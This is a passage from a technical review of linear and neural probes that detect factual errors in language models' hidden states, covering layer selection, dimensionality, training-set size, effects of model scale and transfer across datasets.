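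Test data can still influence the choice of layer. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) picks the layer with the highest validation AUC, but only from layers whose result on the test set was statistically significant. Cho and colleagues chose layers by average AUC on the same held-out folds they used to report results. Their nested check varied only the number of dimensions, so it does not measure the bias from choosing a layer.

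Lee and colleagues combined several layers by averaging the predictions of the five that did best within the training data. This gave an AUC of 0.954, against 0.952 for the single best layer chosen with hindsight. Wang, Cao and colleagues propose a way to choose a single layer without labels, which estimates how many dimensions the hidden states occupy at each layer and picks the first lasting peak. On the question-answering datasets, this did about as well as choosing the layer by validation loss (0.725 for both on Llama, 0.853 against 0.846 on Mistral). Training the probe still requires labels, so the method mainly saves about 20 seconds of computing.

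### How many dimensions, and what kind of classifier?

Cho and colleagues also examined how complex a probe needs to be. They had 11 models read right and wrong answers to each question in TruthfulQA. They compressed the models' hidden states with partial least squares, which finds the combinations of entries that vary most closely with the labels, and trained a classifier on the first few combinations.

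For every model, the probes did best with between two and eight dimensions. For GPT-2, the AUC rose from 0.718 with one dimension to 0.758 with three, then fell to 0.621 with 32. The decline was much smaller for larger models, such as Qwen2.5-14B, where the AUC fell from 0.951 with two dimensions to 0.939 with 32. With the states reduced to eight dimensions, the type of classifier hardly mattered. Checking whether a state was closer to the average correct answer or the average wrong one worked about as well as logistic regression, and more elaborate methods did no better.

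Cho and colleagues conclude that the correctness signal has two to eight dimensions. The results of Lee and colleagues suggest a different reading. They too used supplied answers, and at each model's best layer they compared classifiers on the same hidden states:

| Classifier | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
| Logistic regression on two partial-least-squares dimensions | 0.910 |
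| Logistic regression on five such dimensions | 0.941 |
| Logistic regression on all dimensions, no regularisation | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression on all dimensions, strong regularisation | 0.952 |

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, keeps the classifier from fitting chance patterns. With it, using every dimension beats using five, so the other dimensions also contain useful information. The decline that Cho and colleagues observed was probably due more to overfitting than to a lack of signal in the added dimensions. Whether using more dimensions helps also depends on the amount of training data. Lee and colleagues found that three dimensions beat the full hidden state with up to 200 training examples, while the full state did better with 500 or more.

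Small technical settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Lee and colleagues raised the AUC of logistic regression on instruction-tuned models from 0.935 to 0.957 just by strengthening the regularisation, so a gain of 0.02 over an untuned probe is weak evidence that a new method is better. Cho and colleagues raised the AUC of a difference-of-means probe on GPT-2 from 0.47 to 0.72 by scaling every entry to the same variance.

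The detectors in both studies classify supplied text, and they did much worse on a model's own answers. The AUC of Cho and colleagues' detector fell from 0.957 to 0.688 when they applied it to multiple-choice answers that Qwen2-7B had chosen. In a small test by Lee and colleagues, the difference-of-means direction computed from supplied answers had an AUC of 0.477 on the model's own answers. A probe trained on the model's own answers might do much better than either, but it might need a different number of dimensions.

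Studies disagree on whether neural networks make better probes than linear classifiers. Lee and colleagues found that a neural network scored within 0.002 of a well-regularised logistic regression on all nine combinations of model and dataset. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports differences of at most 0.01 in 12 combinations. But *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) finds neural networks better at flagging individual hallucinated tokens, and Lugoloobi and colleagues found large differences, some favouring neural networks and others favouring linear probes. A reasonable default is to start with a tuned linear probe and switch to a neural network only if the network does better on validation data.

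### How many training examples?

The simplest probes need few training examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got a usable difference-of-means probe from about 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set. Larger models needed fewer questions. Adding trivia questions did not help on GSM8K, where the AUC stayed near chance however many were used, so a shortage of data was not the problem there.

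Cho and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen2-7B with supplied answers, after compression to eight dimensions:

| Labelled examples | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the two averages | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Most of the improvement from adding training examples comes in the first hundred. A paper that compares a probe trained on 50 examples with one trained on 5,000 is therefore partly comparing training set sizes. Very small sets also give unreliable results. With five examples on GPT-2, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.11.

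### A high AUC does not show that the model uses the information

A more flexible classifier can raise the AUC by computing something the model has not computed. Suppose two entries of a hidden state are each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and the answer is correct exactly when the two entries match. Each entry averages zero for both right and wrong answers, and no weighted sum of the two has an AUC above 0.5. A small neural network can multiply the entries and reach an AUC of 1. The hidden state contains the information needed to detect the errors, but the model's later layers may never do this multiplication.

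The same could happen with real arithmetic. The hidden states for "17 × 24 = 398" may contain both factors and the proposed answer. A powerful enough classifier, trained on enough examples, could learn to multiply the factors and check the answer itself. It would detect errors well, but its accuracy would be poor evidence that the language model had computed whether the answer was right.

A linear probe has less room to do this, but its success doesn't show that the model uses the information either, since a model can compute something and then ignore it. Testing this requires changing the hidden states and seeing whether the model behaves differently. Cho and colleagues added their correctness direction to the hidden states of Qwen2-7B while it answered 617 TruthfulQA questions. Its error rate was 61% when they pushed the states towards "wrong" and 52% when they pushed them towards "correct".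 Random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. The effect of the correctness direction was between 3 and 10 points in six models. This is decent evidence that the direction influences answers, although the grading only counted words shared with the reference answers.

Their other two tests provide less evidence about the model. In one, they erased the direction and the AUC fell to chance, which shows that the probe depended on the direction. In the other, they swapped parts of the hidden state between right and wrong answers and concluded that the causal signal fits in at most five dimensions. But they did this on stored hidden states and checked whether a classifier's prediction flipped. They never ran the language model, so the test cannot show how many dimensions the model uses.

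Whether the model itself uses the information a probe reads matters little for error detection, because the probe is useful either way. It does matter when a paper treats a high AUC as evidence that a model "knows" it is wrong.

### What a paper needs to report

To interpret a probe's AUC, a reader needs to know:

- which token the probe reads, how the researchers find it, and how much the model may write after its answer;
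- which layer it reads, and which data they used to choose that layer;
- the type of classifier, the scaling of the hidden states, and how they set the regularisation;
- the number of training examples;
- whether the model under test wrote the answers itself.

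## Are the errors of larger models easier to detect?

The errors of larger models are not consistently easier to detect. When models of different sizes are given the same answers, probes on the larger models tend to do somewhat better. But larger models also make different errors from smaller ones, and when each model is probed on its own answers, the larger model's errors are easier to detect in some comparisons and harder in others. Few of these comparisons vary only size, because the models usually differ in version or training as well.

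### When every model reads the same answers

Cho and colleagues report that their probes' AUC rises with model size within a family. The probes classified the right and wrong answers that come with TruthfulQA, so every model processed the same text. The AUC rose from 0.80 for GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to 0.84 for GPT-2 Large (774 million), and from 0.94 for Qwen2-7B to 0.95 for Qwen2.5-14B.

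This is weak evidence for a trend. Neither gap is larger than the spread the paper gives for individual AUCs (0.02 to 0.04), and the two Qwen models belong to different generations. The Llama models don't follow the pattern, with AUCs of 0.93 at one billion parameters, 0.97 at three billion and 0.92 at eight billion. The biggest jump is between GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B, which are almost the same size but were released about five years apart. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that all their models below one billion parameters are base models and all the larger ones are instruction-tuned, so they cannot separate the effect of size from that of instruction tuning.

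Tan and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which they kept the errors fixed and changed the model that reads them. They took answers that Qwen2.5-7B had given to SciQ questions, where the wrong ones were all self-consistent errors (the model repeated them in all 15 samples). They fed these answers to other models and trained a probe on each reader's hidden states:

| Model that reads the answers | AUC |
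|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote them | 0.825 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 |

The two large readers beat the original model by 0.04 to 0.05. A larger model can presumably answer more of the questions correctly, so its hidden states can reflect a conflict between what it has learned and what it is reading. But it has no such advantage in detecting its own errors, because those are its answers to questions it got wrong.

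### When each model answers for itself

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the signal is strongest and most consistent in Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of their six models. They trained in-advance probes on TriviaQA and tested them on several types of questions, so every row below except the first also depends on how well the probe transfers.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
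|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The larger Llama model's AUC is 0.15 higher than the smaller one's on cities and 0.09 higher on medals, but differs little on trivia and notable people. However, the smaller Llama is a base model from an earlier release, while the larger one is instruction-tuned. On cities, Mistral 7B Instruct matches the 70B model, and the other two models with seven or eight billion parameters, both instruction-tuned, reach 0.84. Size is therefore a poor explanation for the low AUC of Llama 3.1 8B, which is an exception among models of its size. Medals provide better evidence for an effect of size, since none of the five smaller models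 exceeds 0.68 there.

A closer match between the models gives a less favourable result. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, compared instruction-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained a small neural network to predict errors before the model answered, and trained and tested it on the same dataset. ParaRel and Mintaka mainly test factual recall, and Explain asks for long answers. The table also gives the AUC of a score based on token probabilities:

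| Dataset | Probe, 8B | Probe, 70B | Token probability, 8B | Token probability, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Mintaka | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| ParaRel | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Explain | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The probe is clearly worse at detecting the larger model's errors on HotpotQA and about the same on the other three datasets. HotpotQA's yes-or-no questions don't explain the drop, because the AUC still falls from 0.73 to 0.69 without them. A small text model given only the question was also worse at predicting the 70B model's errors, by about 0.05, so most of the drop may have little to do with the hidden states.

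Comparisons between smaller models are just as mixed. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested in-advance probes on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, and the apparent effect of size depended on the label. The AUC fell from 0.84 for the 1.5B model to 0.79 for the 7B model when the label was whether a single greedy answer was right, but rose from 0.76 to 0.80 when the label was whether the most common of five answers was right. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the AUC was 0.91 for the 3B model and 0.90 for the 7B model. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* also finds almost no difference between a 4B and an 8B model, with AUCs of 0.814 and 0.809, or 0.729 and 0.722 after the paper's controls.

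### Two trends that may not be real

Luo and colleagues, who had Qwen3 models write questions about their own unfinished reasoning, report that their probe's predictions improve steadily with size. They measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The paper reports conflicting scores (lower is better). In the text, the score falls from 0.157 for the 1.7B model to 0.121 for the 14B model. A table in the appendix instead gives 0.197 for the 1.7B model, 0.209 for the 4B and 0.195 for the 14B, which shows no trend.

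Even the figures in the text would not show that errors had become easier to detect, because the Brier score depends on how often the model is right. A predictor that always gives the model's overall accuracy cannot distinguish errors from correct answers, yet its Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.12 when that accuracy rises from 80% to 86%. The rank correlation between the probe's score and correctness is more informative. It was about 0.24 for the two smaller models and 0.33 for the 14B model, which is some evidence of an improvement at the largest size.

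*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* covers the widest range of sizes in a single family. It tests a logistic regression on the last hidden state of written solutions to competition maths problems by six Qwen2.5 models:

| Parameters | Problems solved | AUC, cross-validated on 100 problems | AUC on 200 other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 3 billion | 53% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
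| 7 billion | 62% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 14 billion | 65% | 0.76 | – |
| 32 billion | 53% | 0.96 | – |
| 72 billion | 33% | 0.98 | – |

The paper describes this as a dip at intermediate sizes followed by a recovery, and suggests that larger models represent errors in a way that a linear probe can separate more easily. The sample is too small to support this pattern. For the 1.5B model, the AUC fell by 0.19 on new problems, and the paper doesn't report this test for the three largest models. The cross-validated figures also come from the layer that did best in the same cross-validation.

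A bigger concern is that the 72B model solved only 33% of the problems, oddly fewer than the 62% solved by the 7B model from the same family. Some of its failures may come from the set-up, for example if the software cut solutions off or the grader could not read the final answer. A probe at the last token could easily detect such failures without detecting any mistake in the mathematics. The two models with the lowest cross-validated AUCs also solved the most problems, so their AUCs may have dipped because they had fewer obvious failures.

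### What earlier work found

Two studies from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about whether larger models' errors are easier to detect. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on multiple-choice questions from five datasets, using the probability of the answer's letter to predict whether the answer was right. Among the 12 open models, the AUC of this score correlated with model size at 0.58, which was barely significant (p = 0.05). Across all 14 models, the AUC correlated with accuracy at 0.83.

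A model's accuracy matters more than its size. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B both answered about 58% of the questions correctly and had similar AUCs (0.69 and 0.71), although the first is almost nine times as large. Larger models had higher AUCs within the Falcon, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi families, with Llama 3 rising from 0.71 at 8B to 0.82 at 70B, but Mixtral 8x7B had a slightly lower AUC than the smaller Mistral 7B (0.62 against 0.64).

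Lucky guesses explain only a little of this pattern. A weak model makes more of them, and they lower the AUC on multiple-choice questions. But if every question had four options and every error were a blind guess, correcting for luck would reduce the gap between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B only from 0.24 to about 0.21. In the later comparison by Seo and colleagues, token probabilities did better on the larger model for only one of four datasets, which limits how far the result extends. Those questions mostly had open answers, and the two studies computed the score differently.

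Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* that the errors of larger models are harder to detect. They trained models with between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on facts from a database, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. They could therefore check whether a model had seen the right answer in training, which is rarely possible with ordinary models. For each model, they trained detectors to recognise the wrong objects it produced. The detectors' area under the precision-recall curve was lowest for the largest models.

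However, this area falls as errors become rarer, and the largest model was wrong on only about 5% of the facts it had seen. The result therefore does not establish that larger models' errors are harder to rank below correct answers. Hron and colleagues incorrectly state that the area does not depend on the error rate. They also trained their main detectors by fine-tuning all of the model's weights, so these were not probes on frozen hidden states.

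### A changing mix of errors

Even if a larger model's hidden states contain more information about truth, its errors may not be easier to detect. One reason is that scale first removes the errors that are easier to detect. Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors on SciQ and TriviaQA for five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the errors.

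A larger model can make about as many self-consistent errors as a smaller one, but on different questions. It may learn the right answer to some questions that the smaller model consistently got wrong, and consistently give a wrong answer to others on which the smaller model's answers varied.

Wrong reference answers could also keep the count stable, but they are probably not the main cause. When the reference is wrong, a model of any size that knows the right answer would give it consistently and be marked wrong each time. But Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. If faulty references were the main cause, the overlap should be much larger, assuming both models usually know the true answer.

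The effect on the AUC follows from the formula for averaging over kinds of error. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the probe's AUC was 0.79 on self-consistent errors and 0.92 on inconsistent ones. Suppose these figures apply to both a smaller and a larger model, and that the larger one makes as many self-consistent errors but far fewer inconsistent ones:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
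| Self-consistent errors | 300 | 300 |
| Inconsistent errors | 700 | 200 |
| Share of errors that are self-consistent | 30% | 60% |
| Overall AUC | 0.3 × 0.79 + 0.7 × 0.92 = 0.88 | 0.6 × 0.79 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.84 |

The overall AUC falls by 0.04, although the larger model makes half as many errors and neither kind of error is harder to detect. Someone who saw only the two AUCs might conclude that the larger model contains less information about its mistakes.

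This calculation is only an illustration. The error counts are invented, and the two AUCs come from separate probes, each of which Tan and colleagues trained on one kind of error. A single probe trained on both kinds might do worse on each, and its performance on each would probably depend on how common that kind was in its training data. The calculation also assumes that correct answers look the same in both models. But the larger model gets some questions right that the smaller one gets wrong, and its confidence may be lower on these than on easy questions.

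Still, the loss of 0.04 is about as large as the gain Tan and colleagues got by having a 70B model read the 7B model's answers. If a larger model's hidden states make a given error easier to detect, but its remaining errors are of a kind that is harder to detect, the two effects could roughly cancel, as on Mintaka, or either could dominate. Neither Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues nor Seo and colleagues sorted their errors this way, so it's unclear whether the mix of errors explains why their results differ.

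Testing this requires comparing models of different sizes on each kind of error separately. Tan and colleagues did so for one pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B:

| Errors | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ, self-consistent | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| SciQ, inconsistent | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| TriviaQA, self-consistent | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| TriviaQA, inconsistent | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On TriviaQA, errors of the same kind were almost equally easy to detect in both models. This fits the explanation based on the mix of errors, assuming the two models' hidden states are equally informative. On SciQ, both kinds were harder to detect in the larger model, but this difference may not be reliable because it largely disappeared when the probes were trained on TriviaQA and tested on SciQ. In that test, the AUC on self-consistent errors was 0.75 for the 7B model and 0.74 for the 14B model, and the AUC on inconsistent errors was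 0.86 for the 7B model and 0.90 for the 14B model.

### Reasoning models and untested sizes

A model can also become more capable without growing. GPT-OSS-20B has three reasoning settings that use the same weights. On maths, the model solved more problems at the higher settings, but a linear in-advance probe did worse. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested a small neural network as a probe, which had AUCs of 0.79, 0.67 and 0.76 from the lowest setting to the highest. So at the highest setting, some of the information about correctness may still have been present in a form that the linear probe could not use.

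Predictions based on the problem's wording also got worse. On a larger set of competition problems, the rank correlation between a word-frequency predictor and the model's success rate fell from 0.42 at the lowest setting to 0.25 at the highest. Longer reasoning apparently lets the model solve many problems that look hard, and its remaining failures are harder to predict from the question.

For probes that read the finished solution, *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports a result in the other direction. On 200 held-out problems, the AUC was 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, and 0.74 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. The reasoning model was also more accurate. The comparison includes only one model of each type, so the difference could have many causes, but it is as large as most differences that researchers attribute to size.

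The largest model in any of these probe comparisons has 72 billion parameters, and the only AUC for detecting its own errors comes from 100 problems with a suspicious accuracy figure. The better evidence on large models comes from two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, tested on factual questions and simple arithmetic. The reasoning models have 7 and 20 billion parameters, except for a 32-billion-parameter model that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested without prompting it to reason. These experiments don't show whether probes would work better or worse on open models with more than 100 billion parameters, or on the leading proprietary models.

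## Does a probe trained on some questions work on others?

A probe's AUC usually drops on questions unlike those it was trained on, sometimes to chance. Researchers disagree about why. Some think models have one general signal of correctness, which a well-trained probe can find, while others think models have many separate signals, each tied to a skill or subject.

A probe can have a low AUC on new questions for different reasons. If a probe trained on trivia has an AUC of 0.56 on medical questions, it may have learned something other than correctness, or medical errors may be hard for any probe to detect. Training a second probe on medical questions helps to distinguish these explanations.

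### The case for one signal

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, looked for a general signal by training linear probes on 41 datasets at once and testing them on eight others. The test datasets covered three kinds of task absent from the training data: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. The probes judged supplied answers, not answers that the model had written itself.

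With Llama 2 7B, probes trained only on TruthfulQA were 77% to 82% accurate on that dataset but 51% to 54% accurate on the eight test datasets, where guessing would score 50%. Probes trained on all 41 datasets were about 70% accurate on the same eight. Asking the model whether each answer was correct was 65% accurate. Training on more kinds of task generally helped, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

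This is decent evidence that different tasks share some of the signal. But logistic regression reached 79% when its training data included the test datasets, so even very varied training data did not make up for the lack of examples from those datasets. Also, GPT-4 wrote the false answers for several datasets, including TriviaQA, and a probe may have learned some features of its writing style.

Later work found that probes can transfer when they predict whether a model's own answers are correct. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA to make this prediction before the model answers, using the layer that worked best on that dataset. They then tested the probes on five other sets of open questions. Three covered which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and which country won a given Olympic gold medal. The other two were simple arithmetic, such as "What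 is 5 plus 2?", and the word problems in GSM8K.

They compared the probe with two alternatives. One was a logistic regression on a text embedding, a list of numbers that another model computes to represent the question's meaning. It learned from the same trivia questions and labels as the probe. The other was the confidence that the model stated when asked. These are the average AUCs over the six models, with the range for the probe in brackets:

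| Test questions | Probe | Text embedding | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 (0.73–0.83) | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 (0.68–0.83) | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 (0.73–0.88) | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 (0.59–0.77) | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 (0.78–0.86) | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 (0.50–0.60) | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On average, the text embedding does slightly better than the probe on trivia but worse on the other factual questions. The exceptions are Llama 3.3 70B, where the probe is ahead even on trivia (0.83 against 0.76), and Qwen 2.5 7B, where the embedding is ahead on medals (0.62 against 0.59). The probe has therefore learned something that transfers better than knowledge of which trivia topics are hard.

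The trivia-trained probe performs close to chance on GSM8K, even though the hidden states contain a usable signal. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues turned the scores into yes-or-no predictions, probes trained on GSM8K were 65% to 67% accurate, while trivia-trained probes were 50% accurate. These figures evidently give right and wrong answers equal weight. Part of the failure comes from the choice of layer, since choosing it with GSM8K labels would have raised the trivia-trained probe's AUC to between 0.55 and 0.68.

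The six models solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems, which suggests that they mostly answered without writing out their working. The result may not hold for models that reason step by step.

A probe may rank answers well on a new subject but need a different threshold for flagging errors. For Ministral 8B, the probe trained on trivia had an AUC of 0.84 on cities, but with the threshold set on trivia, its accuracy was 50%, compared with 77% for a probe trained on cities. Setting a new threshold may require labelled examples from the new subject.

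### The case for many signals

Orgad and colleagues (2024) tested transfer between all pairs of their ten datasets. For each test dataset, they chose the token and layer that worked best on it, then trained probes at that token and layer on each of the other datasets. Most of the AUCs were above 0.5. But they reported the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, so a probe that tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones would also score above 0.5.

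They then subtracted the AUC of a detector that needs no training, the lowest logit among the tokens of the exact answer. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, transferred probes rarely outperformed this detector. The main exceptions were between datasets that require similar skills, either factual recall (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about films) or common sense (two datasets about who a pronoun refers to, and MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another). Transfer between TriviaQA and maths was better in one direction than the other, which Orgad and colleagues could not explain.

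They conclude that models have separate signals for separate skills, and that most of the apparent transfer reflects information already available in the logits. The subtraction does not fully support the claim about logits, because two detectors can have the same AUC and catch different errors. The baseline is also much weaker on some datasets than on others. The lowest logit had an AUC of 0.75 on TriviaQA but only 0.53 on Winobias, one of the pronoun datasets, which may be part of why transfer within the common-sense group looks good.

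Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, report a sharper drop. They examined individual neurons, the units inside each layer's feed-forward block, instead of whole hidden states. Each neuron's score was its activation multiplied by the length of the vector through which it affects the hidden state. A logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero then picked out a small set of neurons that predict errors. These are the average AUCs over five models with three to eight billion parameters:

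| Trained on | Trivia | Law | Finance | Science | Morals | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Law | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Finance | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Morals | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

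The average is 0.783 within a subject and 0.563 across subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different subjects involve different populations of hallucination neurons.

The drop in AUC is clear, but the evidence for separate populations of neurons is weaker. The classifiers chose among at least 320,000 neurons using at most 1,000 questions per subject. When the researchers retrained a classifier on the same subject with a different random seed, on average only 47% of the neurons selected by either version were selected by both. Different subjects could therefore yield different neurons even if the underlying signal were the same. Changing the activity of the selected neurons also had no significant effect on how often the models hallucinated.

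The datasets differ in format as well as subject. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that law and science transfer to each other because both need structured reasoning, but the datasets' shared multiple-choice format could also explain it. The moral and code questions have two possible answers, and a model that favours one of them will be wrong mostly when the other is right. A classifier could learn this bias on one task and then rank wrong answers above right ones on another. That might explain some AUCs far below 0.5, such as 0.21 for one model when the classifier was trained on code and tested on morals, which Vaddi and Vaddi attribute to interference between neural pathways. Small samples could also contribute, since some test sets had as few as 26 answers.

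Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a reason why a probe can do well on data like its training data but fail on other data. They used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people have marked hallucinations in models' responses to three tasks: answering questions from documents, summarising, and turning structured data into text. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text responses, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

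A rule that flags every data-to-text response as a hallucination, and nothing else, had an AUC of 0.71, about the same as several published detectors. A probe could easily learn this rule, because a logistic regression on the hidden states identified the data-to-text task perfectly. Logistic regression scored 0.80 at detecting hallucinations on the three tasks combined, but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task.

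When Dubanowska and colleagues trained the logistic regression on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD, its AUC was 0.51. The AUC of Azaria and Mitchell's neural network fell from 0.75 to 0.55. The 0.51 may overstate the failure. The logistic regression's AUCs closely match its average recall over the two classes, which suggests that the researchers computed them from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. If so, a misplaced threshold could produce an AUC near 0.5 even if the ranking had partly transferred, as with Ministral on cities. The neural network's AUCs do not appear to have this problem, so they still support the conclusion that transfer was poor.

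The tests of transfer between the three RAGTruth tasks are less informative. Logistic regression scored 0.45 to 0.56 on tasks it had not seen, but only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task it was trained on, so there was little signal to transfer.

### How one signal can look like many

A probe can fail to transfer even when the training and test questions share a signal. The probe may combine that signal with clues that work only on its training data, and those clues can outweigh the shared signal.

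Suppose that right and wrong answers in dataset A differ by 1 unit along a direction common to all datasets, and by 2 units along a direction that is useful only in A. The hidden states also vary randomly in every direction, with a standard deviation of 1. With enough data, the difference-of-means probe is $w = (1, 2)$. If $g$ is the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores,

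$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On A, the gap is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{5}$. On a new dataset, only the common direction separates right from wrong, so the gap falls to 1 while the standard deviation stays at $\sqrt{5}$.

| Probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Trained on A, tested on A | 0.94 |
| Trained on A, tested on a new dataset | 0.62 |
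| Average of probes from 16 datasets, tested on a new one | 0.74 |
| Common direction alone | 0.76 |

Averaging the 16 probes helps because the common part is the same in all of them, while each private clue appears in only one and shrinks to a sixteenth of its size. More data from A would not help. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the variety of the training data matters more than its volume.

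The example also shows why the angle between two probes is weak evidence of whether they share a direction. Two probes from different datasets would have a cosine similarity of only 0.2, even though both contain the common direction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the directions from their smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular to each other, except for cities and notable people. They suggest that some of these probes had picked up clues specific to their dataset.

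A private clue's relationship to correctness can also reverse in a new dataset. If A's clue separated right from wrong answers there by 1 unit in the opposite direction, the gap would be 1 − 2 = −1 and the AUC would be 0.38.

### Can better training fix the problem?

If private clues are to blame, removing them from the labels should improve transfer. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* tests a way to do this on three models with two to three billion parameters. The experimenters sampled answers to TriviaQA questions and added the word "True" or "False" after each one. The probe had to predict whether the added word was appropriate:

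| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | 1 |
| Correct | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

With equal numbers of each case, neither the answer nor the added word predicts the label by itself. For example, even if wrong answers tend to be longer, length alone doesn't predict the label, because half of the long answers have the label 1.

The experimenters trained small neural networks on these labels and compared them with networks trained in the usual way, to predict correctness from the end of the answer. Both learned only from TriviaQA. Each cell gives the AUCs for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, in that order:

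| Test questions | Usual labels | True/False labels |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.77, 0.75, 0.62 | 0.76, 0.69, 0.73 |
| HaluEval | 0.65, 0.69, 0.61 | 0.74, 0.71, 0.68 |
| PopQA | 0.54, 0.64, 0.59 | 0.65, 0.68, 0.57 |

Probes trained on the new labels do better in five of the six transfer tests, although they do worse on TriviaQA for two of the three models. The paper takes this as evidence that ordinary labels let probes exploit clues specific to the dataset. But it acknowledges that the labels may not be the cause, because the two kinds of probe also read different tokens.

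The paper's other explanation for poor transfer is that linear probes are too simple. With the True/False labels, the neural network scored higher than every linear probe in five of the six transfer tests. On HaluEval with Gemma, for instance, it scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for the best linear probe. The exception was Qwen on PopQA, where a difference-of-means probe scored 0.67 and the network scored 0.57.

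This comparison is hard to interpret because the labels give a non-linear classifier an advantage. Each label depends on whether two things match, which a neural network can learn to detect, as in the earlier example with entries of +1 and −1. The network can also reintroduce the confounders that the design should remove, by learning that "True" goes with short answers and "False" with long ones. The paper raises this possibility but does not test it.

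The linear results are therefore more informative about the model. The best linear probe for Llama had an AUC of only 0.61 on TriviaQA, but it did slightly better on new questions, with 0.63 on HaluEval and 0.66 on PopQA. A linear probe can't compute the match, so the model must have represented at least some of it.

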